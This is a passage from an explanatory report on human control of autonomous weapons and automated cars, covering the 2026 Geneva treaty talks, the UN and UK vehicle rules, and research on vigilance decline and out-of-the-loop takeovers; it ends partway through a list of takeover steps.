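The experts' text went to the convention's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so their opposition blocked the proposal.

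Instead, the expert group received a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and then recommend its legal form. The conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

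Supporters of a treaty have several reasons:

- **Risk to people.** The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, since their targets may be civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It wants a treaty to prohibit such weapons.
- **Targets that change status.** Most weapons of this kind could be limited to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC's counterexample is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to civilian use before the weapon strikes.
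- **Consistency and responsibility.** Austria fears a patchwork of national interpretations. Panama argues that without human control it would be hard to decide who is responsible for a war crime.
- **Timing.** Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots coalition want rules before these weapons become entrenched in military practice, as they argued in a joint statement that Human Rights Watch (2026) published before the conference.

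At the September meeting that the United Nations transcribed, Russia replied that existing humanitarian law applies in full and that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm to civilians in war. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. India favoured further deliberation, noting that the technology is changing quickly and that countries face different threats. It did not want rules that would stigmatise new technology or impede legitimate research. The United States asked for more time to clarify how existing law applies and for states to exchange information about their practice.

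Russia and the treaty's supporters rightly agree that existing law applies, but they disagree about whether it is specific enough. Roff and Moyes's point about the word "attack" seems to me the strongest argument for new rules: a state can sincerely promise to judge every attack and still send a weapon across a province based on one judgment.

A binding treaty wouldn't necessarily make compliance easier to test. The ICRC acknowledged during the expert talks that even the stronger draft set no precise limit on the area or time in which a weapon may operate. Later negotiators could also agree on good tests but put them in a non-binding document.

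### Cars whose drivers must keep watching

Partial automation (Level 2) requires the driver to supervise the system constantly, which is a form of direct control. Countries differ in how they support this supervision.

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can investigate defects and seek recalls afterwards. As of 2025, no federal standard specified how well a Level 2 system as a whole had to perform or how it had to monitor the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, had urged NHTSA to set requirements for monitoring. NHTSA relied largely on crash information, and in 2021 it ordered companies to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system had been in use within the 30 seconds before the crash.

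These reports are useful for finding defects but of little use for assessing supervision. In the illustrative model above, a crash report records a dangerous event that the driver missed. When a driver brakes in time, there is normally nothing to report. The reports also omit the total distance such cars have driven with the system on, so they can't be used to calculate a crash rate.

Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, including EU members, Japan and the UK, examine a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers "driver control assistance systems" (Level 2 systems). Authorities check the maker's safety analysis and test the car on tracks and public roads. The maker must report safety problems after the car goes on sale, and must not describe the system in a way that leads customers to overestimate it.

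The regulation also requires the car to monitor the driver. Sensors check for signs of disengagement, such as hands off the wheel or eyes off the road. If the driver doesn't respond to increasingly urgent warnings, the system must try to bring the car safely to a stop. Authorities can test all of this by having a driver look away and timing the warnings. These tests assess the car, and the regulation does not require a trial in which ordinary drivers have to catch the system's mistakes. A driver with hands on the wheel and eyes on the road may pass the sensor checks without noticing a stopped lorry.

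At first, Regulation 171 allowed manoeuvres such as lane changes only if the driver started or confirmed them. Later amendments let the system start some of them itself on motorways, which moved the driver from "in the loop" to "on the loop" for those manoeuvres.

In 2025 Tesla announced that it was working with the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, on European approval for its supervised driving system, which steers, brakes and changes lanes on city streets as well as motorways. It planned to show that the system complied with Regulation 171 and to obtain exemptions for behaviour that the regulation did not cover. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law allows such exemptions for new technology if the maker shows that it is at least as safe as the ordinary rules require. A national authority can grant a provisional approval for its own territory, and other EU countries can choose to accept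 it. Safety evidence for a supervised system always reflects both the car and its drivers, so a good record with attentive drivers in one country may not carry over to less attentive drivers elsewhere.

China has been moving from guidance towards a mandatory standard. In 2025 its industry ministry told carmakers to stop exaggerating what their systems could do. That September it published a draft national standard for Level 2 systems and proposed applying it to new models from 2027. The draft included performance tests and required systems to detect whether drivers had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. This made it closer to the UN approach than to the American one, and like the UN approach it tested the monitoring equipment rather than the driver.

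### Cars whose drivers may look away

Under conditional automation (Level 3), the person must take over on request. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. UN regulators adopted it in 2020 with a limit of 60 kilometres an hour, and later raised the limit to 130 and allowed automatic lane changes.

The regulation calls the car's request a transition demand. A typical one goes as follows:

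1. The system recognises that it will soon reach the end of its operational design domain, for example because the motorway ends.
2. It alerts the person with visual and other signals and goes on driving.
3. If the person doesn't respond, it makes the warning more urgent within four seconds.
4. If there is still no response, it slows down in its lane and stops with its hazard lights on. Except in emergencies such as a severe fault, it must wait at least 10 seconds from the start of the demand before doing so.

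In 10 seconds a car travels about 170 metres at 60 kilometres an hour and about 360 metres at 130. The system has to drive safely over that distance and brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. Level 3 therefore depends much less than Level 2 on a person reacting at once.

The car must also check that someone is available to take over. The person has to be in the driver's seat with the belt fastened, and the system has to detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head or body movements, in the previous 30 seconds. These signs show that the person is probably awake, but not that they could understand the traffic ahead within 10 seconds.

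Tests of the system include following another car, avoiding a stationary obstacle and reacting when a vehicle cuts in. For the cut-in, the regulation's guidance assumes a competent and careful human driver who takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. If such a driver could avoid the collision, the system should avoid it too. The regulation applies this standard of human performance to the system, but sets no corresponding figure for a real person who has just looked up from a film.

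The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in separating a car's safety from the person's attention. It counts a vehicle as driving itself only if the vehicle's equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that is safe only because its driver is watching therefore doesn't qualify as self-driving. The government must set safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

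Some vehicles that qualify will still need a "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they can take the controls. This person doesn't have to watch the road while the car drives. They must be fit and licensed to drive, and must respond to a transition demand within the period it allows. The car must give them enough time to prepare and deal safely with the situation if they do nothing. A company must take responsibility for how an authorised car drives itself. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the whole system into operation in the second half of 2027.

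British regulators therefore have to assess the car with an inattentive person inside, a condition they can reproduce, and don't need to estimate how many mistakes a supervisor would catch. A learner's test doesn't include a transition demand, but if the person fails to respond to one, the car should stop rather than go out of control. The person's response still matters, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is a danger.

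### Keeping the human and removing the driver

The table compares these rules by what each expects of the person and what anyone checks.

| Rule | Person's task | Checks on the machine | Checks on the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive 3000.09 | Judge the use of force | Technical tests, realistic trials, legal review | Training; no required success rate |
| Geneva text of 2026, not binding | Exercise control and judgment, directly or indirectly | No common test | No common test |
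| US rules for Level 2 | Watch the road and intervene | Crash reports, recalls; no dedicated standard as of 2025 | Ordinary licence |
| UN Regulation 171 (Level 2) | Watch the road and intervene | Safety analysis, track and road tests | Licence; car monitors signs of engagement |
| UN Regulation 157 (Level 3) | Take over on request | Safety analysis, track and road tests | Licence; car monitors signs of availability |
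| UK Act, with a user-in-charge | Take over on request | Safe and lawful driving without a supervisor | Ordinary licence |

Firlej and Taeihagh noticed that such rules differed in purpose. In the American documents they studied, which run to 2018, the Pentagon wanted more automation but treated human judgment as something to preserve, while the Department of Transportation treated the driver as a temporary backup. In its 2018 guidance, the department said that federal vehicle rules would "no longer assume" that a driver is human or that anyone is on board. It expected safety drivers to help during road tests but did not intend to rely on them in the long run.

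States were at different stages of dropping the requirement for a person in the driver's seat of an automated vehicle. Illinois and Connecticut required a licensed person there who was prepared to take control, but neither specified which tasks that person had to perform or under what conditions. Florida, Arizona and several others did not require anyone. Firlej and Taeihagh found no state that tested whether a vehicle could properly identify the cars, pedestrians and signs around it, the equivalent of a driver's eye test, so some states had dropped the requirement before any such test existed.

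The two fields have different aims for good reason. A passenger wants to arrive, and loses nothing if a machine that drives safely makes all the decisions on the way. More reliable software would weaken the case for a driver, but a commander would still have a duty to judge whether an attack is worth the harm.

Since 2018 the contrast has become less sharp in practice. The Geneva text allows indirect control, and states such as Israel and Türkiye insist that it doesn't require continuous human control of a weapon. Carmakers and transport regulators also rely on indirect control when they remove the driver, but the UK and the UN vehicle regulators combine it with tests of how the machine behaves without human help. Governments in the weapons talks agreed on the principle but postponed the tests.

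A car without a driver inside can still have a human supervisor. The California rules that Firlej and Taeihagh describe allowed cars with nobody inside if companies connected them to remote operators, who needed a driving licence and a two-way link to the cars. One operator could monitor several cars and take over when necessary, and the requirements that Firlej and Taeihagh list include no limit on how many.

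## Why attention falls when a machine does most of the work

Rules that require a human supervisor rely on that person to notice a rare mistake after long periods in which nothing goes wrong. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the Second World War. They agree that people usually get worse at it within about half an hour, but still argue about why. Studies of drivers suggest that some people also stop trying to watch the automation as they get used to it.

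### Mackworth's clock

British aircrews hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for small blips on long flights. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter on tank crews. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* dates the request to 1943, and Mackworth published the first major results in 1948.

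Mackworth devised a test that reproduced the monotony of the job. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface, one step a second, and had to report whenever it skipped a step. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one step in a hundred.

Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. People who had the break recovered completely. In later experiments of many kinds, this decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

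Mackworth also had one group watch the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. The only message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting made them perform worse overall, but their performance rose sharply when the call came. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so the interruption may have helped more than the encouragement.

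Mackworth gave another group a second display, which showed an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone after an hour. He warned them to be on high alert and expect more signals at that point, but they did no better. This result casts doubt on rules that rely on telling drivers to stay attentive.

An observer is still fairly useful after a fall of 10 percent. How much the fall matters depends on how good the person was at the start and how much harm a single miss can do.

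### Seeing less or reporting less

An observer may miss more signals because they have become harder to tell apart from everything else, or because the observer sees them as well as before but now wants more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by counting false alarms as well as correct detections.

Suppose a radar operator unconsciously scores each echo by how much it looks like an aircraft. Harmless echoes score 0 on average and aircraft score 2. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1. The operator reports any echo that scores above 1.5, a threshold also called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, so here it is 2.

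This operator reports 69 of every 100 aircraft, but only 60 later in the watch. The invented numbers below show three ways this could happen.

| Operator's state | Spread | Threshold | d′ | Aircraft reported, per 100 | Harmless echoes reported, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 69 | 67 |
| Stricter threshold | 1 | 1.75 | 2 | 60 | 40 |
| Lost sensitivity (noisier impressions) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 60 | 227 |
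| Not watching 13% of the time | 1 | 1.5 | 2 while watching | 60 | 58 |

Detections alone do not distinguish these operators, but false alarms fall if the threshold has become stricter and more than triple if the operator's impressions have become noisier.

People in vigilance tests seldom raise false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that when the false-alarm rate starts near zero, it has almost no room to fall, so a stricter threshold for reporting a signal looks just like lost sensitivity.

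Researchers have disagreed about the cause of this decline since 1963, when two of the first teams to apply signal detection theory to it reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter threshold, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate describe two later reviews. In the 1970s, Swets reviewed about 30 further applications of the theory and found that thresholds consistently became stricter, while sensitivity often did not change and otherwise fell by about 20%. But when See and colleagues combined 42 later studies in 1995, most of the 138 experimental conditions showed some loss of sensitivity.

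Thomson and colleagues then argued that much of this loss of sensitivity was a measurement artefact caused by the lack of false alarms. They asked people to watch a series of words and report any that named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects, while for another, some named creatures without four legs, which are easier to report by mistake. When the researchers compared only the four-legged creatures with these decoys, the loss of sensitivity disappeared, but people's threshold for reporting a word still became stricter.

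Fraulini and colleagues criticised both the theory and the methods behind this argument. Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact is real but think it is going too far to rule out lost sensitivity in every kind of monitoring task. They also describe a reanalysis of one large dataset in which the evidence for lost sensitivity was replaced by evidence for lapses, periods when people did not respond at all.

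The distinction matters in cars, where a driver supervising automation responds to a stopped lorry by braking or taking the wheel rather than by pressing a button to report it. A driver whose threshold has become stricter may see the lorry clearly but wait a little longer for the car to deal with it. That driver would still pass the hand and eye checks that some rules require.

### Exhausted, bored or thinking of something else

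Signal detection theory describes the decline in attention but doesn't explain it. One explanation is that watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than the person can restore them. If so, people's attention should decline faster when the task is more demanding, and they should find watching tiring.

People miss more signals when harmless events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. In a 40-minute simulated drive in a partially automated car, participants detected fewer hazards when researchers made the monitoring more demanding, and their performance declined over the drive. They also reported high workload and stress, which suggests that supervising the car is not a rest from driving.

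Another explanation is underload, meaning that too little happens to keep the person alert. If so, extra activity and stimulants should both help. Adams and colleagues gave people complex displays with between 6 and 36 possible signal sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although they missed many signals throughout. But Loeb and colleagues found that extra mental demand helped only up to a fairly low level, beyond which the decline returned. Stimulants do seem to work, in other animals as well as people. Klein and Feltmate report that nicotine, amphetamine and caffeine reversed the decline in two-year-old rats, and that caffeine reduced a similar decline in jumping spiders.

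A third possible explanation is mind-wandering. The person's eyes may stay on the display while their thoughts go elsewhere. If so, they should watch normally between spells in which they report nothing, not even false alarms. The evidence for lapses supports this, though briefly nodding off would produce the same pattern.

The benefit of Mackworth's half-hour break fits all of these accounts, since a break would rest a tired person, rouse a bored one and help someone whose mind had wandered to refocus. The telephone call is more informative because it improved performance without giving anyone a rest, which is hard to explain if the participants had simply run out of mental resources.

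People may also be adjusting sensibly to what they see. Participants often begin by expecting more signals than they get, then learn how rare signals are and become more reluctant to report one. Klein and Feltmate report that an analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this explanation for the stricter threshold. People who start with frequent signals also keep detecting more of them after signals become rare, which suggests that early expectations last. This is a problem for supervising a good machine, because the supervisor is right to expect that it will almost certainly be fine for the next minute.

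Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover all the findings, and this seems right to me. A driver on an empty motorway at night may have too little to do, while someone supervising a car among cyclists and delivery vans may be working very hard.

### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

Operators have a reason to trust automation because it does useful work, unlike the clock in Mackworth's test. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the consequences for industrial plants, with examples from aircraft. The paper begins with designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them. These designers automate whatever they can and leave operators the rest, including checking that the automation works.

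Bainbridge cited Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The claim is stronger than the clock results, which show a moderate decline, but the argument also holds with a weaker claim. If people are poor at watching for rare faults, engineers have to add an alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. An operator will not do this well if the equipment has run acceptably for a long time. Managers can make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

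Even an operator who stays alert can struggle to supervise a computer. A company installs the computer because it controls the process better than a person, and then asks a person to check it. If the computer takes more factors into account and decides faster, the operator can't verify each decision in time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control, so the operator notices the problem only after it has become harder to correct.

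Bainbridge called the job of monitoring an automated process "very boring but very responsible". She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

*Ironies of Automation* is mainly an argument and contains little data on how well people monitor machines. A later experiment, first reported in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), provided some. In a simple flight simulator on a computer, 24 adults steered with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand while software monitored four gauges.

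Sixteen faults occurred in every 10-minute block. When the software detected one, it showed a red warning light and corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice that a pointer had moved off centre and press a key. For some participants, the software caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between catching 14 in one block and 9 in the next.

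The two groups did about equally well in the first block. From the second block on, people with the varying software caught significantly more of the faults that the software missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant software remained low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off. The constant group then improved but did not catch up.

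Participants whose software had constant reliability did about equally badly whether it caught 56% or 88% of the faults. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people decide early how good the automation is, and that constant performance gives them no reason to reconsider. In the harm model used earlier, the share of dangerous events that a driver misses might therefore depend both on how often the car goes wrong and on how predictable it seems. The subgroups were small, though, so the experiment could have failed to detect a real difference between them.

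Some of the neglect also followed from the researchers' instructions. They told participants that the software was imperfect and needed supervision, but also to focus on the steering and the fuel. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people in all, including a test without the competing work. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught faults very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability was constant.

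So people in these experiments relied too much on the machine only when it performed steadily and they had something else to do, such as managing fuel tanks. A driver using partial automation usually has a phone, which can compete for attention in the same way.

### What drivers do as they get used to the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab studied drivers' attention by lending people cars fitted with cameras. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 to use as they liked. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that adds lane-centring.

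IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that volunteers at first behaved much the same with and without the automation. By the end of the month, they were more likely to handle a phone while using Pilot Assist than while driving manually, and over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were about as disengaged as when driving manually, or less so. This suggests that automating the steering affects attention more than automating the speed.

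The 12-fold increase sounds alarming partly because drivers rarely take both hands off the wheel when driving manually. In a larger study of the same model of car, people did so for less than 1% of the time on motorways and similar roads. Looking at and handling other things was much more common.

That larger study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), followed 29 drivers from the Boston area for four weeks each. Analysts coded the video second by second for activities that needed both eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or operating the central screen. They counted only driving above 25 miles an hour on motorways and similar roads. Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the drivers fell into three groups.

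All three groups were more distracted when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually. In the first two groups, the odds of distraction with Pilot Assist rose from the first two weeks to the next two, much as in the 2021 study. The third group was heavily distracted from the start, and its members spent over 30% of their time with Pilot Assist on distracting activities, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

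The third group also had the most insistent reminders to hold the wheel, but the reminders did not necessarily cause the distraction. The researchers had recruited these drivers for their heavy motorway use and had changed the training to stress the system's benefits instead of its limitations. Reagan told IIHS that the team could not say whether the software changes accounted for the differences.

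Another IIHS and AgeLab study gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial warnings rose by 26% while the rate of escalated ones fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how quickly they needed to nudge the wheel. Around the warnings, they also looked away from the road more often and did more things unrelated to driving.

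*Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving* surveyed people who regularly used one of three partial driving systems, including 202 Autopilot users. All three groups said they were more likely to do other things while driving with the system on. Some thought those activities were safer with the system on than without it.

In *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) analysed everyday driving with Level 2 systems on, and with the systems available but inactive. They concluded that drivers tend to shift their attention away from driving when the automation is on. Drivers who were new to Level 2 took longer over tasks on the central screen and instrument panel than experienced users did.

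The AAA Foundation, a road safety research body, published results suggesting that drivers had a higher workload under Level 2 automation than without it, which is harder to reconcile with a fall in attention. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* used a detection response task, in which people respond to repeated signals while they drive. Slower or missed responses indicate that driving is taking up more of their attention. The foundation interprets the results to mean that these drivers may have been paying more attention to their surroundings.

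Both findings could be true. A driver who is taking part in a test and responding to signals every few seconds may supervise the car conscientiously and find it demanding, but the same driver may be less attentive on the fortieth commute with a phone on the passenger seat. A high workload can also mean that the driver is struggling to understand the automation rather than watching the road well.

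In the field studies, drivers choose when to switch the automation on, and they may do so on easy roads where they would have looked at a phone anyway. This could explain part of the difference between automated and manual driving, but it is a less convincing explanation for why the same drivers' behavior changed over four weeks. The studies also measure what drivers do with their hands and eyes, which is only indirect evidence of how many hazards they would miss.

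### How far a laboratory watch resembles a real one

Laboratory experiments, by contrast, count missed signals precisely, but in tasks that few people ever do. Klein and Feltmate think much of the research has "a degree of unreality", partly because psychologists wanted clean tests of their theories. The vigilance researcher Jerison recalled Don Norman suggesting that experimenters induce more false alarms so that they could use signal detection theory. Jerison worried that this would remove what made the task a test of vigilance.

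Signals are more frequent in these experiments than on the road. Mackworth's pointer skipped about every two minutes while the signals were running, and Parasuraman's software left the person at least two faults to catch every 10 minutes. A good driving system may go for weeks without a dangerous mistake. If people adjust their thresholds to what they have seen, laboratory results may understate how hard it is to supervise such a car.

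Other differences make real supervision easier. Most laboratory signals are brief, and longer signals are easier to detect, up to about four seconds. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when signals remain in view. A stopped lorry stays in view until the driver avoids it or hits it, so a momentary lapse need not be serious. Practice may also help. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they could recognise the signals automatically, and their performance then held steady throughout the watch. Experienced drivers probably recognise brake lights similarly, but they have far less practice at recognising that their own car has failed to respond to those lights.

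For weapons, the research began with the failure of the radar observers over the Bay of Biscay. *Vigilance and Target Detection* applies the later laboratory findings to tank crews, who search the ground and sky for engine noise, broken vegetation or the glare from an aircraft canopy. They work in heat, noise and vibration, often after disrupted sleep, and may wait a long time before anything happens.

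An air-defence crew supervising a battery in automatic mode and a drone operator watching an empty road both have tasks closer to the wartime radar watch. The battery's crew has to watch the machine's decisions as well as the sky. The same decline in attention is reasonable to expect in such crews, although this is inferred from radar watches and laboratory tasks, not measured in the crews themselves. The signals they watch for can also be brief, so a crew member who looks away at the wrong moment may have no second chance to notice that the battery has misidentified something.

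## Why operators lose track of the situation and take over late

A supervisor can watch a machine continuously and still fail because they don't understand what it is doing. People who hand a task to automation are slower to notice problems than people doing the task themselves, and they find it harder to take back control. Researchers call this wider difficulty the out-of-the-loop problem.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, divide the problem into falling vigilance, excessive trust, lost situational awareness and the decay of manual skill. Poor vigilance and excessive trust help explain why a supervisor misses a fault. Lost awareness also explains why a supervisor who has noticed the fault may need many seconds to respond effectively.

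### Perceiving, understanding, foreseeing

The standard account of situational awareness comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who in 1995 divided it into three levels, which are unrelated to SAE's levels of driving automation. At the first level, a person perceives the things around them. At the second, they understand what those things mean, and at the third, they predict what will happen next.

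*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, gives the example of a tactical commander. At the first level, the commander knows where the enemy forces are, what type they are and what they can do. At the second, the commander understands how the arrival of several enemy aircraft affects the mission. At the third, the commander can predict where and how those aircraft will attack, and so choose a response.

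A driver using partial automation might see a lorry ahead in the same lane. To understand the situation, the driver must realise that the lorry is stationary and that the car has not begun to slow down. To foresee what will happen, the driver must realise that the car will hit the lorry in about four seconds. The driver may look at the lorry the whole time without understanding the situation or foreseeing the crash.

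Supervising also gives the driver more to understand. All drivers have to work out what other road users are doing, but those driving by hand already know whether they intend to brake. A supervisor also has to work out what the car has detected and what it will do next, mostly from how it moves.

Weapons crews can make the same kind of error. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Puscas attributes the mistake partly to an overly complex display, which gave the controllers the false impression that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The crew had perceived the aircraft, but they misunderstood what it was and wrongly expected an attack.

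### Measuring awareness by stopping the simulation

Asking people how aware they feel is not very informative, since they can't report what they have missed. Endsley's alternative, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, tests them instead:

1. The participant performs a task in a simulator.
2. At a random moment, the experimenter freezes the simulation and blanks the displays.
3. The participant quickly answers questions about the situation as it was at that moment.
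4. The experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's record.

In a driving simulator, researchers might test perception by asking the driver "Where is the nearest car?", understanding by asking "Is it closing on you?", and foresight by asking "Will you have to brake in the next few seconds?" Scoring the three kinds of question separately can show which part of the driver's awareness failed.

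The method has limits. Participants who expect questions may watch more carefully than usual. They also answer from memory, and a driver might brake correctly for a car but not remember it a moment later. A good score doesn't prove that the person would have acted in time, so researchers often combine the questions with a test of what people do when the automation stops.

Kaber and Endsley used both methods with 30 university students, who had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two, the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked questions. In the other two, they simulated failures by handing the whole task back to the student three times, for a minute each time.

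### What happened when the automation stopped

The experiment that did most to link lost awareness to slow recovery was by Endsley and Esin Kiris, in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a choice. The experiment compared five divisions of the work:

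| Condition | What the system did | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | Decided and acted |
| Decision support | Suggested an option | Decided and acted |
| Consent | Chose an option and carried it out if the person agreed | Agreed or refused |
| Veto | Chose an option and carried it out unless the person objected | Watched and could object |
| Full automation | Chose and acted | Watched |

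In weapons terminology, the person in the consent condition was "in the loop" and the person in the veto condition was "on the loop."

The expert system then failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves. Low awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Full automation caused the most harm, while people who had kept some part in the decisions did better. The harm was mainly to understanding, as participants could still report the basic facts but were worse at interpreting them.

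Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations for why operators lose track of the situation, including complacency and changes in feedback, and concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. A person who watches a computer choose a route can skip comparing the alternatives. When the computer fails, that person has to start the comparison from scratch, whereas someone who had been choosing the route would remember why one option was better.

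In their experiments on complacency, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught faults efficiently when watching the gauges was their only job. Endsley and Kiris's participants also had only one job, but they still lost some of their understanding. So taking away a supervisor's phone may make faults easier to spot without making the supervisor ready to deal with them. But Endsley and Kiris's participants were students deciding on routes, and a delay that is harmless in that task might be fatal on a motorway.

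A small experiment with professional pilots also suggests that it helps to leave operators part of a decision. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), twelve pilots tracked a target and monitored instruments by hand while a computer helped with a separate targeting task. In one condition, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. In another, the computer did the whole targeting task, including the weapon's release. The pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when they controlled the release. The evidence is modest because there were only twelve pilots, and it doesn't show how well they judged the targets.

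### Does more automation always make recovery harder?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at one stage of a task, such as analysing information, or if it also took over a later stage, such as choosing an action.

The original experiments seldom reported effect sizes in a comparable way, so Onnasch and colleagues used rankings. For each experiment, they calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two rankings agree. A tau of 1 means the outcome rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell with every increase, and 0 means there was no overall trend.

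| Outcome | Average tau as automation increased |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | −0.34 |
| Situational awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to improve everyday performance and reduce workload, but worsen recovery from a breakdown. Puscas notes that researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall farther. Tau describes only the direction and consistency of a trend, so −0.34 doesn't mean people performed 34% worse. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

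The trade-off was much sharper in six experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose an action. Average tau was 0.68 for everyday performance and −0.90 for recovery. In a car, the two kinds of automation roughly correspond to highlighting a hazard on the windscreen and braking for it. Partial automation goes well beyond analysing information, since the car chooses how to steer and brake and then does it.

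Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object to applying these findings to complex workplaces. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, an experiment with air traffic controllers, measured how well people resumed their main task after a breakdown, and it found that the degree of automation had no effect. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own study of licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator, the operators' awareness improved as more of the procedures were automated.

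Their criticism is a good reason not to assume that a trained air-defence crew will respond as students do. But one study of professionals that found no effect is weak evidence that none exists, and the nuclear study did not report how well operators recovered from a breakdown. It is harder to tell whether car drivers would respond more like the students or the professionals, because they have years of practice at driving but may have had less training with the automation than the students had with their laboratory tasks.

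Which part of the work a machine does also matters. In Kaber and Endsley's experiment with the boxes, students dealt with the most boxes when they planned the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. They did worse when they and the computer generated strategies together, perhaps because this overloaded them. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that leaving the execution to the computer helped only while the computer worked, and made recovery worse after a failure. A designer who tests a system only when everything is working could therefore choose an arrangement that performs badly after a failure.

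### A takeover from start to finish

Suppose a car under conditional automation is approaching roadworks that close its lane, while the person in the driver's seat is reading on a tablet. The car chimes and displays a request to take over. The person then has to get through six steps:

1. **Noticing:** hearing the chime and realising that it is a takeover request.
2. **Looking up:** putting the tablet down and looking at the road.
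3. **Understanding:** finding the cones, the closed lane and the van alongside.
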